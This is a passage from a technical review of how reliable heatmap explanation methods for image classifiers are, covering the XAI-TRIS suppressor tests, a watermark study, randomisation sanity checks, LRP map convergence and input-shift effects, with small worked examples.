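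Whether the heatmap itself is wrong depends on its purpose. Replacing the wall pixel in the bright room with 0 would raise the output from 1 to 4. The output depends on that pixel, so someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour needs to know about it. But a heatmap that highlights such a pixel would mislead a doctor looking for signs of a disease in a scan. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, use a definition that suits the doctor, counting a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. Under this definition, region perturbation can reward an error, because a heatmap that ranks a suppressor highly may make the score change quickly.

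### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark and colleagues built images to test how suppressors affect heatmaps. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and combines a noisy background with one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. The T and L shapes determine the class. In some versions of the task the shapes stay in fixed positions, and in another their position and rotation vary between images. In a further version, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they are both brighter or both darker than the background, or one is brighter and the other darker.

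The backgrounds were made from white noise, heavily smoothed white noise, or ImageNet photographs. Neighbouring pixels in white noise are unrelated, but smoothing gives nearby pixels similar values. This turns pixels beside a shape into suppressors, since the network can use them to estimate and subtract the background under the shape.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods, including gradient saliency, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP, on three types of network, one of which was a convolutional network with four convolutional layers and max-pooling. They ran every method with its software's default settings. The results varied so much between tasks and networks that they could not name a best method. Within one task and network, most methods scored about the same, so LRP did not have the large lead it had in CLEVR-XAI.

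Smoothing the background lowered the scores in most cases, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. They saw the effect most clearly in the share of importance inside the shape when the shapes moved and rotated. However, they had also adjusted how strongly the shapes stood out so that the networks could learn each task. In the moving-shape task, the weight of the shape in the image was 0.575 on white noise but 0.375 on the smoothed background, and a fainter shape could also lower the score. The two-shape task is a cleaner comparison because the weight was 0.1 on both backgrounds.

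A Laplace filter, which marks edges without using the network, beat nearly every method on the smoothed backgrounds when the shapes moved, and also in the task with two shapes. This is probably because the shapes have clear edges and a smooth background has few. A high score in such a test may therefore show only that the relevant object stands out, not that the heatmap describes the network.

### A watermark with and without meaning

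The same doubt applies to one of the best-known successes of heatmaps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark when a network distinguished horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class than the other, and they credited LRP with revealing that the network relied on it. But LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been unrelated to the class.

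Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The group includes all three researchers behind *XAI-TRIS*, who were already critics of these methods. They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

- In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a light, translucent watermark.
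- In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, so it gave no information.
- In the third version, none of the training pictures had it.

The networks trained on class-linked watermarks learned to use them. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. This was 92% when the test pictures had the same link between watermark and class, and 79% when the link was removed. Networks trained on balanced watermarks scored about 89% in both cases.

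If heatmaps mainly show which features are informative, the watermark should receive much more importance in the class-linked version than in the balanced one. Clark and colleagues measured the watermark's relative importance by dividing the average absolute score of its pixels by the average over the whole picture. They calculated this ratio at the same position in each test picture, with and without the watermark. The table gives the averages for cats. The values for dogs were slightly lower when the watermark was present.

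| Heatmap | Watermark in test picture | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | Present | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Deconvolution | Absent | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| LRP-ε | Present | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | Absent | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| LRP-α2β1 | Present | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| LRP-α2β1 | Absent | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.13 |

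Adding the watermark to a test picture raised the watermark's importance under every method and every kind of training. The highest values came from networks trained without it. A Laplace filter, which doesn't use the network, gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it, similar to the values from methods that do. The results were similar when the watermark appeared in random positions.

Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in these values each factor explains. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% for deconvolution, 54% for LRP-α2β1 and 67% for LRP-ε. Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2% for deconvolution and 3% for both versions of LRP. They concluded that salience, or how strongly a structure stands out in the image, influences the heatmaps far more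 than what the network has learned does.

The figure of 2 to 3% somewhat understates the effect of training. The calculation includes pictures without a watermark, where training could make little difference, and the large contrast between pictures with and without one adds to the unexplained variation. For cats, adding the watermark raised its importance under LRP-α2β1 by 1.10 after class-linked training and by 0.79 after balanced training, so the first rise was almost 40% larger. For LRP-ε the rises were 0.80 and 0.68. The heatmaps respond to what the network learned, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the information a feature carries can contribute.

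This response would not help someone with only one network to inspect. They would see a watermark with perhaps 1.8 or 2.1 times the average importance and have nothing to compare that figure with. The horse heatmap alone is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but it can give a researcher a reason to check how the watermark is distributed across the classes, or to paste it onto pictures of cars and see whether the network's prediction changes.

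### What the watermark study leaves open

A feature can influence the output without being informative, as the wall pixel did. The networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when it appeared: their ranking probability fell from 90% on clean pictures to 87% on the balanced test set. A heatmap that highlights the watermark may correctly reflect this disturbance. Clark and colleagues did not measure how much the watermark changed each picture's class score, so their results are stronger evidence against using heatmaps to find informative features than against the heatmaps' faithfulness.

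They also used absolute values, which removed the signs of the LRP scores. A class-linked watermark should consistently count as evidence for "dog" and against "cat", while a balanced one might push some pictures towards "dog" and others towards "cat". Suppose the watermark's relevance for "dog" is always 5 in the first case and alternates between 5 and −5 in the second. The average absolute value is 5 in both cases, but the signed averages are 5 and 0. Signed LRP scores might therefore distinguish the two kinds of training better, though the study did not test this.

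Clark and colleagues kept the default settings because users in practice have no correct answer to tune against. For LRP, they chose the α and β values that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used, which makes the comparison with the horse example fair but leaves out the LRP composites that later became common. They used one small network architecture for each study and did not test gradient saliency or guided backpropagation. They also did not control the information in the animals themselves, so the animals might have received as much importance as the watermark.

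### Bright pixels and inverted colours

Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark study with inverted colour values (1 for the darkest colour, 0 for the brightest) to find out whether the methods respond to brightness or to edges. The images still showed the same content, and newly trained networks classified them about equally well. But the effect reversed for LRP-ε, where adding the watermark lowered its relative importance in all three versions. With deconvolution, adding the watermark still raised its relative importance in all three. It also did so with LRP-α2β1, although the paper's results and discussion are inconsistent about whether this held after balanced training.

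The reversal follows from the close relationship between LRP-ε and gradient × input. If a network multiplies each pixel by 2, a watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 contributes 1.8 and a background pixel with a brightness of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Inverting the values changes the pixels to 0.1 and 0.7. A network can compute the same outputs by using a weight of −2 and adding a constant of 2 for each pixel, but the contributions are now −0.2 and −1.4. The watermark pixel's importance has fallen from three times the background pixel's to one seventh of it.

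The gradient would be 2 in the first network and −2 in the second, so a gradient map that uses magnitudes would not change. The same is true of deconvolution if only the weights at the pixels change sign. This makes the missing gradient test a serious gap, since gradient saliency might have avoided the most striking failure in the study. (Changing the colour code is a special case of shifting the input, which the section on stability covers.)

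A second study by the same group changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 30,000 COCO photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as separate hue, lightness and saturation values. In the class-linked version of the data, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a baseline version, they gave every picture the same symmetrical distribution of lightness values. They then compared the importance given to lightness with the average importance given to hue, lightness and saturation.

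Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness values more importance in brighter test pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution showed no visible change after balanced or baseline training. After class-linked training, it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, as a method that detects informative features should.

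Deconvolution had the lowest scores of the four methods in CLEVR-XAI, so its success here is surprising. It was the only method in this study that does not use the input values to score pixels. With LRP, brighter pictures automatically increase the contributions that the method divides up. Deconvolution's success may therefore reflect insensitivity to brightness more than an ability to find useful information. It did not separate class-linked from balanced watermarks any better than LRP did.

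Salience also cannot explain LRP's high scores in CLEVR-XAI. Every object stands out from the grey surface, and the average scene has 6.5 objects. A map that spread its scores evenly over all object pixels would have a mass accuracy of about 0.16 on the target, far below LRP's 0.85. To do better, a heatmap has to change with the question, which an edge filter's output cannot do. The cat and dog pictures had no such question to separate one conspicuous structure from another, and the watermark study did not include the version of LRP that did best in CLEVR-XAI.

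## Whether the heatmap depends on the trained weights and the chosen class

The watermark study changed what the networks had learned and compared the resulting heatmaps. A more direct check is to change only the class, using the same picture and network. If a heatmap shows why a network gives a photograph a high score for "cat", the heatmap for "dog" should look different. The heatmap should also change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP often produce nearly the same heatmap after either change.

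### One map for every class

Mahendran and Vedaldi observed in 2016 that deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps barely change when the backward pass starts from a different output unit. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16 with a photograph of a tabby cat. They started the backward pass from the highest-scoring class and then from several random classes. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

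They then took 10,000 ImageNet images, picked two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those two classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. The same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the class labels are meaningless. A large distance therefore shows that the gradient map depends on which output is chosen, but doesn't show that the map marks the evidence for that class.

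In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed despite the new label.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie and colleagues explain these results by showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. They begin with a network that has one convolutional layer, one output layer and random weights. The argument has four steps:

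1. For each patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are active on the patch and have a positive weight to the chosen class.
2. A filter $w$ is active on a patch $y$ only if $w^\top y$ is positive, so every filter in the sum points at least slightly in the direction of the patch.
3. Random filters point in all directions. The parts of the active filters that differ from the patch cancel on average, and the part that they share with it remains.
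4. The class weights are also random and unrelated to the filters. Another class selects a different set of filters with the same average, so the result does not depend on the class.

If the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average in the third step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert} .$$

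Each patch thus produces a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to a reconstruction of the picture. Dividing by $\lVert y \rVert$ removes differences in strength between patches, so the reconstruction has more even contrast than the original.

A two-pixel patch is enough to check this. Take $y = (2, 1)$ and eight unit-length filters pointing in directions 45 degrees apart, starting with $(1, 0)$. Let the network contain two copies of each filter, one with an output weight of 1 and the other with −1. The copies cancel, so the class score is 0 for every patch.

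| Backward pass | Filters that pass a signal | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Both copies of the four active filters | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | Positive copies of all eight filters | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive copies of the four active filters | (2.41, 1) |

Guided backpropagation returns a map close to the input patch even when the network computes nothing. For the patch $(1, 2)$, it returns $(1, 2.41)$. Reversing all the output weights gives a second class but leaves both maps unchanged. In a real random network, the gradient and deconvolution sums do not cancel exactly, and Nie and colleagues show that the remainder is random noise.

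The reconstruction requires both the backward ReLU, which stops the negative copies from cancelling the positive ones, and the forward condition, which selects the filters that resemble the patch. In deconvolution, max-pooling makes nearly the same selection. If the network in the example pooled each filter with its opposite, every deconvolution signal would go to the active member of the pair, and the map would again be $(2.41, 1)$. Real pooling groups neighbouring positions instead of opposite filters, so the selection is less exact.

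Small filters also help, because the number of filters needed for a good average grows with the size of the patch each one covers. According to Nie and colleagues, an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours. In a fully connected network, each unit takes in the whole image. Even with 70,000 units and a small image of 64 by 64 pixels, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

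Training makes the reconstruction selective by changing the filters. Trained first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the layers above random. The guided backpropagation map lost more of the background as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Loading the trained weights of the fully connected layers, which turn the detected features into a class, made almost no difference.

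Their mathematical argument for trained networks is weaker than the one for random networks. They compared the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer, found similar histograms, and concluded that the two units would produce almost the same map. But units with weights $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ have identical weight histograms and still respond most strongly to different inputs. The measurements on 10,000 images and on the partly trained networks are better evidence.

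*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps more favourably, as displays of the input information that the network uses rather than as scores for the inputs. This interpretation fits the selective reconstruction. It would make guided backpropagation a reasonable picture of what the convolutional layers let through, but not an explanation of one class score.

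### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the question into a general test:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, until no trained weights remain.
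4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original one.

In another version of the test, they randomised only a single layer at a time. They measured similarity in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixel scores (with and without signs) and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the patterns in small windows of two images. They tested Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks that classify digits and pictures of clothing.

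The gradient map changed when the weights did, but Adebayo and colleagues reported that the guided backpropagation map did not change at any stage on any network. For one X-ray from a competition on estimating children's bone age, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were practically indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues compared the method with an edge detector, which produces similar pictures without using a network.

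Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that early convolutional layers affect the map most. Sixt and colleagues reproduced the failure for the upper layers with different software, so that part of the result remains.

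The gradient × input map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation of its absolute values with those of the original map stayed well above zero, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the remaining similarity to the pixel values, which stay the same however much the gradient changes.

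Zero-valued pixels can make heatmaps from unrelated networks correlate strongly. If half of an image's pixels are 0 and two unrelated random networks each produce a gradient × input map, both maps rank those pixels last by absolute score and order the rest at random. The rank correlation of the absolute scores is then 6/7, or about 0.86. Black backgrounds take up much of a typical picture of a handwritten digit, so a high correlation on such images is weak evidence that a method ignores the weights.

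Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training images. The gradient maps of these networks differed substantially from those of normally trained ones. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

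The three-pixel network shows the main patterns on a small scale. Its input is still $(2, 1, 0)$, with A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0. Replacing the output weights $(1, -1, 2)$ with $(1, -4, 1)$ lowers the class score from 2 to −1.

| Heatmap | Original output weights | New output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2, 1) | (−3, 5, 1) |
| Deconvolution | (−1, 3, 5) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
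| LRP-ε, ε near 0 | (0, 2, 0) | (−6, 5, 0) |
| LRP-α1β0 | (4/3, 2/3, 0) | (−2/3, −1/3, 0) |

Guided backpropagation gives the same map for a positive and a negative score. The LRP-α1β0 map changes only in size and sign, and still puts twice as much relevance on the first pixel as on the second. These weights were chosen to show this effect, since with only three hidden units, other weights could change both maps. A large network does not need specially chosen weights to show it.

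### Why LRP-α1β0 maps converge

Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvolution and tested LRP only with the ε rule, in an appendix. Sixt and colleagues extended the test to many more methods and found that LRP-α1β0 and several related methods also fail it. On VGG-16, LRP-α1β0 maps of one picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical. When both maps were scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

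The cause is repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries. One layer of LRP-α1β0 multiplies the relevance by a matrix, and each column of the matrix shows how one upper unit divides its relevance among the units below. The entries are never negative, and each column sums to 1. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$
Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
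Z^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
Z^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.583 & 0.556 \\ 0.417 & 0.444 \end{pmatrix} .
$$

The left column is the map when all the relevance starts at a "cat" unit, and the right column is the map when it all starts at a "dog" unit. After one layer, the maps are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, which rank the two pixels in opposite orders. After three layers, the maps are almost the same. Their values at each pixel differ by 0.3 after one layer, 0.09 after two, 0.027 after three, and about 0.000006 after ten.

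The gap shrinks with every layer because each new column is a weighted average of the previous ones, and an average lies between the values that go into it. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of the matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, even when the layers have different sizes and different matrices. Every column of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of one pattern, so the upper layers can change the strength or sign of the map but not its pattern. The proof excludes certain cases, such as matrices in which two columns never overlap.

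Because the proof concerns infinitely many layers, Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16 to see what happens after only 16 layers. When the matrices had no negative entries, the columns of their product became identical, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

Convolutional layers slow this convergence because each unit passes relevance only to a small patch. With 1×1 filters, the relevance would converge separately at each position, and the upper layers could still determine how much each position receives. Larger filters overlap and gradually mix the positions.

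To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started with two random relevance vectors in an upper layer, propagated both downward, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means the results point in the same direction. They used 200 images, with five random vectors for each.

| Method | Convergence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backprop | Yes | Proof and measurement |
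| LRP-α2β1 | Yes | Measurement |
| LRP-α5β4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 | Measurement |
| Composite of LRP-0 and LRP-αβ | Within regions on VGG-16, across the image on ResNet-50 | Measurement |
| LRP-0 | No | Equals gradient × input without biases |
| DeepLIFT | No | Measurement |

In a six-layer network, the median cosine for LRP-α1β0 already exceeded 0.999999. The converging methods also gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random class, with an SSIM close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

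Columns can still converge when some entries are negative. For example, if LRP-α2β1 gives the columns $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ at each layer, after two layers they are $(5, -4)$ and $(-4, 5)$, which are almost the same pattern with opposite signs. On VGG-16, larger values of α and β reduced convergence but made the maps noisier. Sixt and colleagues did not report on LRP-γ, but it approaches LRP-α1β0 as γ grows, so large values of γ probably have the same problem.

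DeepLIFT propagates the differences between an image's activations and those of a reference image, such as a blank one. It separates positive from negative relevance but lets negative weights turn each into the other. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT also converged.

The result for composites matters because they had the best localisation scores among the LRP versions that Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared. On VGG-16, LRP-0 in the fully connected layers keeps class information, but the convolutional layers lose some of it. Changing the top weights made whole regions of the map stronger or weaker but did not bring out different details within them. On ResNet-50, even this regional effect disappeared. The last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters mix nearly all of them.

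LRP-α1β0 maps nevertheless changed with the question in CLEVR-XAI. This is consistent with the proof, because a new question changes the activations and therefore the matrices. In an ordinary classifier, selecting a different class for the same picture does not change the activations.

### Subtracting the maps of the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp also noticed in 2018 that LRP maps for different classes look alike, and proposed contrastive LRP to fix this. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, the method computes one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes combined. It divides each map by its sum, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps only the positive values.

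In the matrix example, the three-layer maps for "cat" and "dog" are $(0.583, 0.417)$ and $(0.556, 0.444)$. Subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map gives $(0.027, -0.027)$, and keeping the positive part gives $(0.027, 0)$ for "cat". Subtracting in the opposite order gives $(0, 0.027)$ for "dog". The two maps no longer overlap because subtraction removes the pattern they shared.

Displaying the existing difference of 0.027 at full brightness makes it look larger. After ten layers, a difference of 0.000006 would produce the same pictures. Sixt and colleagues therefore conclude that contrastive LRP does not solve the underlying problem. They also reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that LRP maps look alike because the backward pass lacks ReLU masks and pooling positions.

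Their criticism of contrastive excitation backprop is similar. This method introduces negative values only in the last fully connected layer, so adding fully connected layers below it would make the maps converge again. But the small remaining differences can still be useful, as the method's success in the pointing game showed. The subtraction helps as long as some class information reaches the pixels, and the size of the remaining difference indicates how much.

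### Does a faithful map have to change?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped develop LRP, disputed using the randomisation test to rank methods. They started from conflicting test results. Guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than gradient-based methods in the randomisation test. But when the researchers covered parts of images with patches from a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several LRP versions clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

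Their first objection concerns SSIM. The part of SSIM that compares the patterns in two windows, A and B, is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two windows, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero and so gets an SSIM near zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test.

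If a method always draws the same edges, whatever the network has learned, its maps are identical before and after randomisation, and this part of SSIM is 1. If the edges have variance 1 and we add noise with variance 3, drawn afresh for each map, the covariance between the maps is still 1 but each map's variance is now 4. The value therefore falls to about 2/8, or 0.25. The noisy method looks far more sensitive to the weights, even though its edges still don't depend on them.

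Binder and colleagues suggest that this explains the gradient's good result, because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. This is only partly convincing. The gradient's speckle is the exact slope of the network's function and changes when new weights change that slope, whereas the added noise is random. The SSIM objection shows that low similarity does not prove a map is informative, but it does not show that the gradient passes the test by accident.

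The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network in place. The partly randomised network is $g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the lower layers that keep their weights and $g$ is the random layers above. If $\varphi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must score that pixel near zero both before and after randomisation.

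Strong activations also tend to remain important after the weights are randomized. If two units have activations of 10 and 1 and their new weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the first unit makes the larger contribution in absolute value 94% of the time. The sign of its contribution may change, but a map of absolute scores would look similar.

Binder and colleagues computed heatmaps for VGG-16 with an LRP composite, before and after randomising the layers beyond the twelfth with five different sets of random numbers. The surface of a lake and an area of grass had little relevance both before and after randomisation, while facial features and the outline of a fish kept strong positive or negative relevance. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising one layer could leave the class scores clearly correlated with the original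 ones, in which case a faithful map should also stay similar.

These arguments weaken comparisons based on small differences in similarity, but they do not explain why LRP-α1β0 maps converge. The maps are almost identical even when only the chosen class changes, a test that leaves the weights and activations unchanged and so requires no randomisation. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT produced clearly different maps on the same images. The proof by Sixt and colleagues also does not rely on SSIM.

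The choice of pictures also affects the result. In one experiment in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each picture contained a digit and a shape. One network learned to recognise the digit and another the shape. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the object that determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation can pass such a test if the convolutional layers learn to ignore the other object. This difference is harder to see with an ImageNet photograph of a single prominent object, because the object stands out with or without training.

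### A different calculation behind a similar map

*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the randomisation test in 2026. With LRP-ε on VGG-16, the maps before and after full randomisation still had a rank correlation of 0.341, ignoring signs. With LRP-α2β1 on a vision transformer, the correlation was 0.454, the highest of any method compared.

The paper also measured whether the backward calculation itself, its game of random paths from the output to the pixels, had changed. The Hellinger distance between two networks compares the probabilities $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ that they give to each path $\zeta$:

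$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}} .$$

The distance is 0 if all the probabilities agree and 1 if the two networks have no path in common. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel, and one network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is 0.6 and the distance is 0.63, but the pixel receives a total relevance of 1 in each network, so the heatmaps are identical.

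When the researchers randomised the networks from the top, this distance rose at the first layer and soon reached about the same level as for fully random networks. Across images, it was almost unrelated to how similar the maps were, with rank correlations no stronger than 0.19. So the calculation changed even where the maps stayed similar, and adding up the paths at the pixels removed the information about that change.

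However, the distances are for the gradient and LRP-αβ, so they do not directly explain the figure of 0.341 for LRP-ε. A simpler explanation is that LRP-ε is close to gradient × input, so the pixel values themselves can keep the order of the scores similar after the weights have changed. The correlation also does not account for sign changes, which were the first changes to appear for gradient × input in the earlier test.

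The distance may help a researcher who can inspect the paths, but not someone who sees only the heatmap. The paper acknowledges that the "map-level failure stands".

### What passing and failing can show

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. Passing is not sufficient, since a method that outputs random numbers would also pass. The gradient changes with the weights and the class, but this does not show that it ranks pixels well, and it did badly in several perturbation tests.

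Even if passing the test is only a necessary condition, the threshold must be reasonable. A faithful map need not change completely when part of the network stays the same, and a method that multiplies by the pixel values will produce somewhat similar maps whatever the weights. A correlation of 0.341 is hard to interpret without knowing what correlation the picture alone would produce. One way to estimate that baseline is to multiply the picture by random gradients, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

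A heatmap that stays the same when the upper layers change cannot reveal an error in those layers, and one that stays the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot show why the network scored one class above the other. Such maps may still be adequate for other purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where small local features can indicate the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence, so the upper layers may matter less.

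For a user with one trained network, the most practical check is to compute the map for a second class on the same picture. This check uses no random weights, so it avoids the objection that half-random networks are unrealistic. It works best on a picture that contains both classes, such as a cat and a dog, because the two maps should highlight different animals.

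## Stability under small input changes and repeated training

If a tiny change to an image barely affects the class score but completely changes the heatmap, a viewer cannot know which map to believe. The same problem arises when training a network twice on the same data produces two equally accurate networks with different heatmaps. A heatmap should, however, change when the chosen class changes.

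### Why gradient maps jump

In the three-pixel network, the gradient map jumped from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(-2, 4, 5)$ when the third pixel passed 0.5 and unit C switched on. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same units are active and jumps when a unit switches on or off. The class score doesn't jump, because the unit's output is zero at the switching point.

Samek and colleagues argue that LRP and deconvolution avoid such jumps because they lack the gradient's on-off condition. Montavon and colleagues propose a measure of this property. It compares the heatmaps $R(x)$ and $R(x')$ of two images and takes the largest value over all pairs:

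$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2} .$$

The measure divides the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps by the Euclidean distance between the images. If a map jumps anywhere, the measure is infinite, because the distance between the images can shrink to zero while the difference between their maps does not.

Their example is a network with two non-negative inputs that outputs the larger one:

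$$f = \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 + x_2) .$$

They plot the maps without giving values for the measure, but the values are easy to calculate. The table compares two inputs on either side of the line $x_1 = x_2$.

| Heatmap | Input (1.01, 1) | Input (1, 1.01) | Change divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 |
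| Gradient × input, LRP-ε with ε near 0 | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| LRP-α1β0 | (0.51, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.51) | 1.4 |
| Deconvolution | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

Moving the inputs ten times closer together would make the first two ratios about ten times larger. The 1.4 for LRP-α1β0 is the maximum over all pairs. Montavon and colleagues also moved a handwritten "2" across the image and tracked the relevance in each quarter. The maps from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input varied strongly, although the class score changed little. The maps from deep Taylor LRP, which uses α1β0 in the hidden layers, were reasonably continuous.

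These values match the three-pixel network, where LRP-ε with a very small ε also jumped and LRP-α1β0 did not. LRP-α2β1 can jump too. In the earlier example, a nearly black pixel that was a unit's only negative contributor received a relevance of −4 at a brightness of 0.001 but would receive none at 0.

Deconvolution has the best possible score in the table, but its map is the least useful. It gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every input, including $(3, 0)$, where the whole output comes from the first pixel. A map that doesn't depend on the input is perfectly stable, so the measure can identify erratic maps but can't show that a stable map is correct.

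### Adding a constant to every pixel

Some changes to the input should have no effect. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with first-layer biases adjusted to compensate. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, and an input shift $m$, the new bias is $b - w^\top m$. Every unit therefore keeps the same activation, and both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.

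Kindermans and colleagues found that the gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input and LRP did not. They tested the version of LRP that divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions. They did not test deconvolution, but it would also give identical maps, since it uses only the weights and the positions of the pooling maxima.

In the three-pixel network, for example, subtracting 1 from each pixel turns the input $(2, 1, 0)$ into $(1, 0, -1)$, and biases of 3 for unit A, 0 for B and 2 for C restore all the activations.

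| Heatmap | Original input | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Deconvolution | (−1, 3, 5) | (−1, 3, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Gradient × input, LRP-ε with the bias in the denominator | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| LRP-α1β0 without the bias | (4/3, 2/3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

Multiplying by the input makes zero a reference point, because pixels with value zero get no relevance. In the original digits these are the background pixels, and after the shift they are the fully inked strokes. Inverting the colours, which reversed the watermark result for LRP-ε, combined such a shift with a change of sign.

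The changed map is defensible, since a contribution measured from black is a different quantity from one measured from white. But the user must then know which colour the software stores as zero, and the heatmap does not show this.

The LRP rule for the pixel layer that uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values, $l$ and $h$, avoids the problem. If the user shifts both limits along with the image, the contribution becomes

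$$(x_i + m)\,w_{ij} - (l + m)\,w_{ij}^+ - (h + m)\,w_{ij}^- = x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^- ,$$

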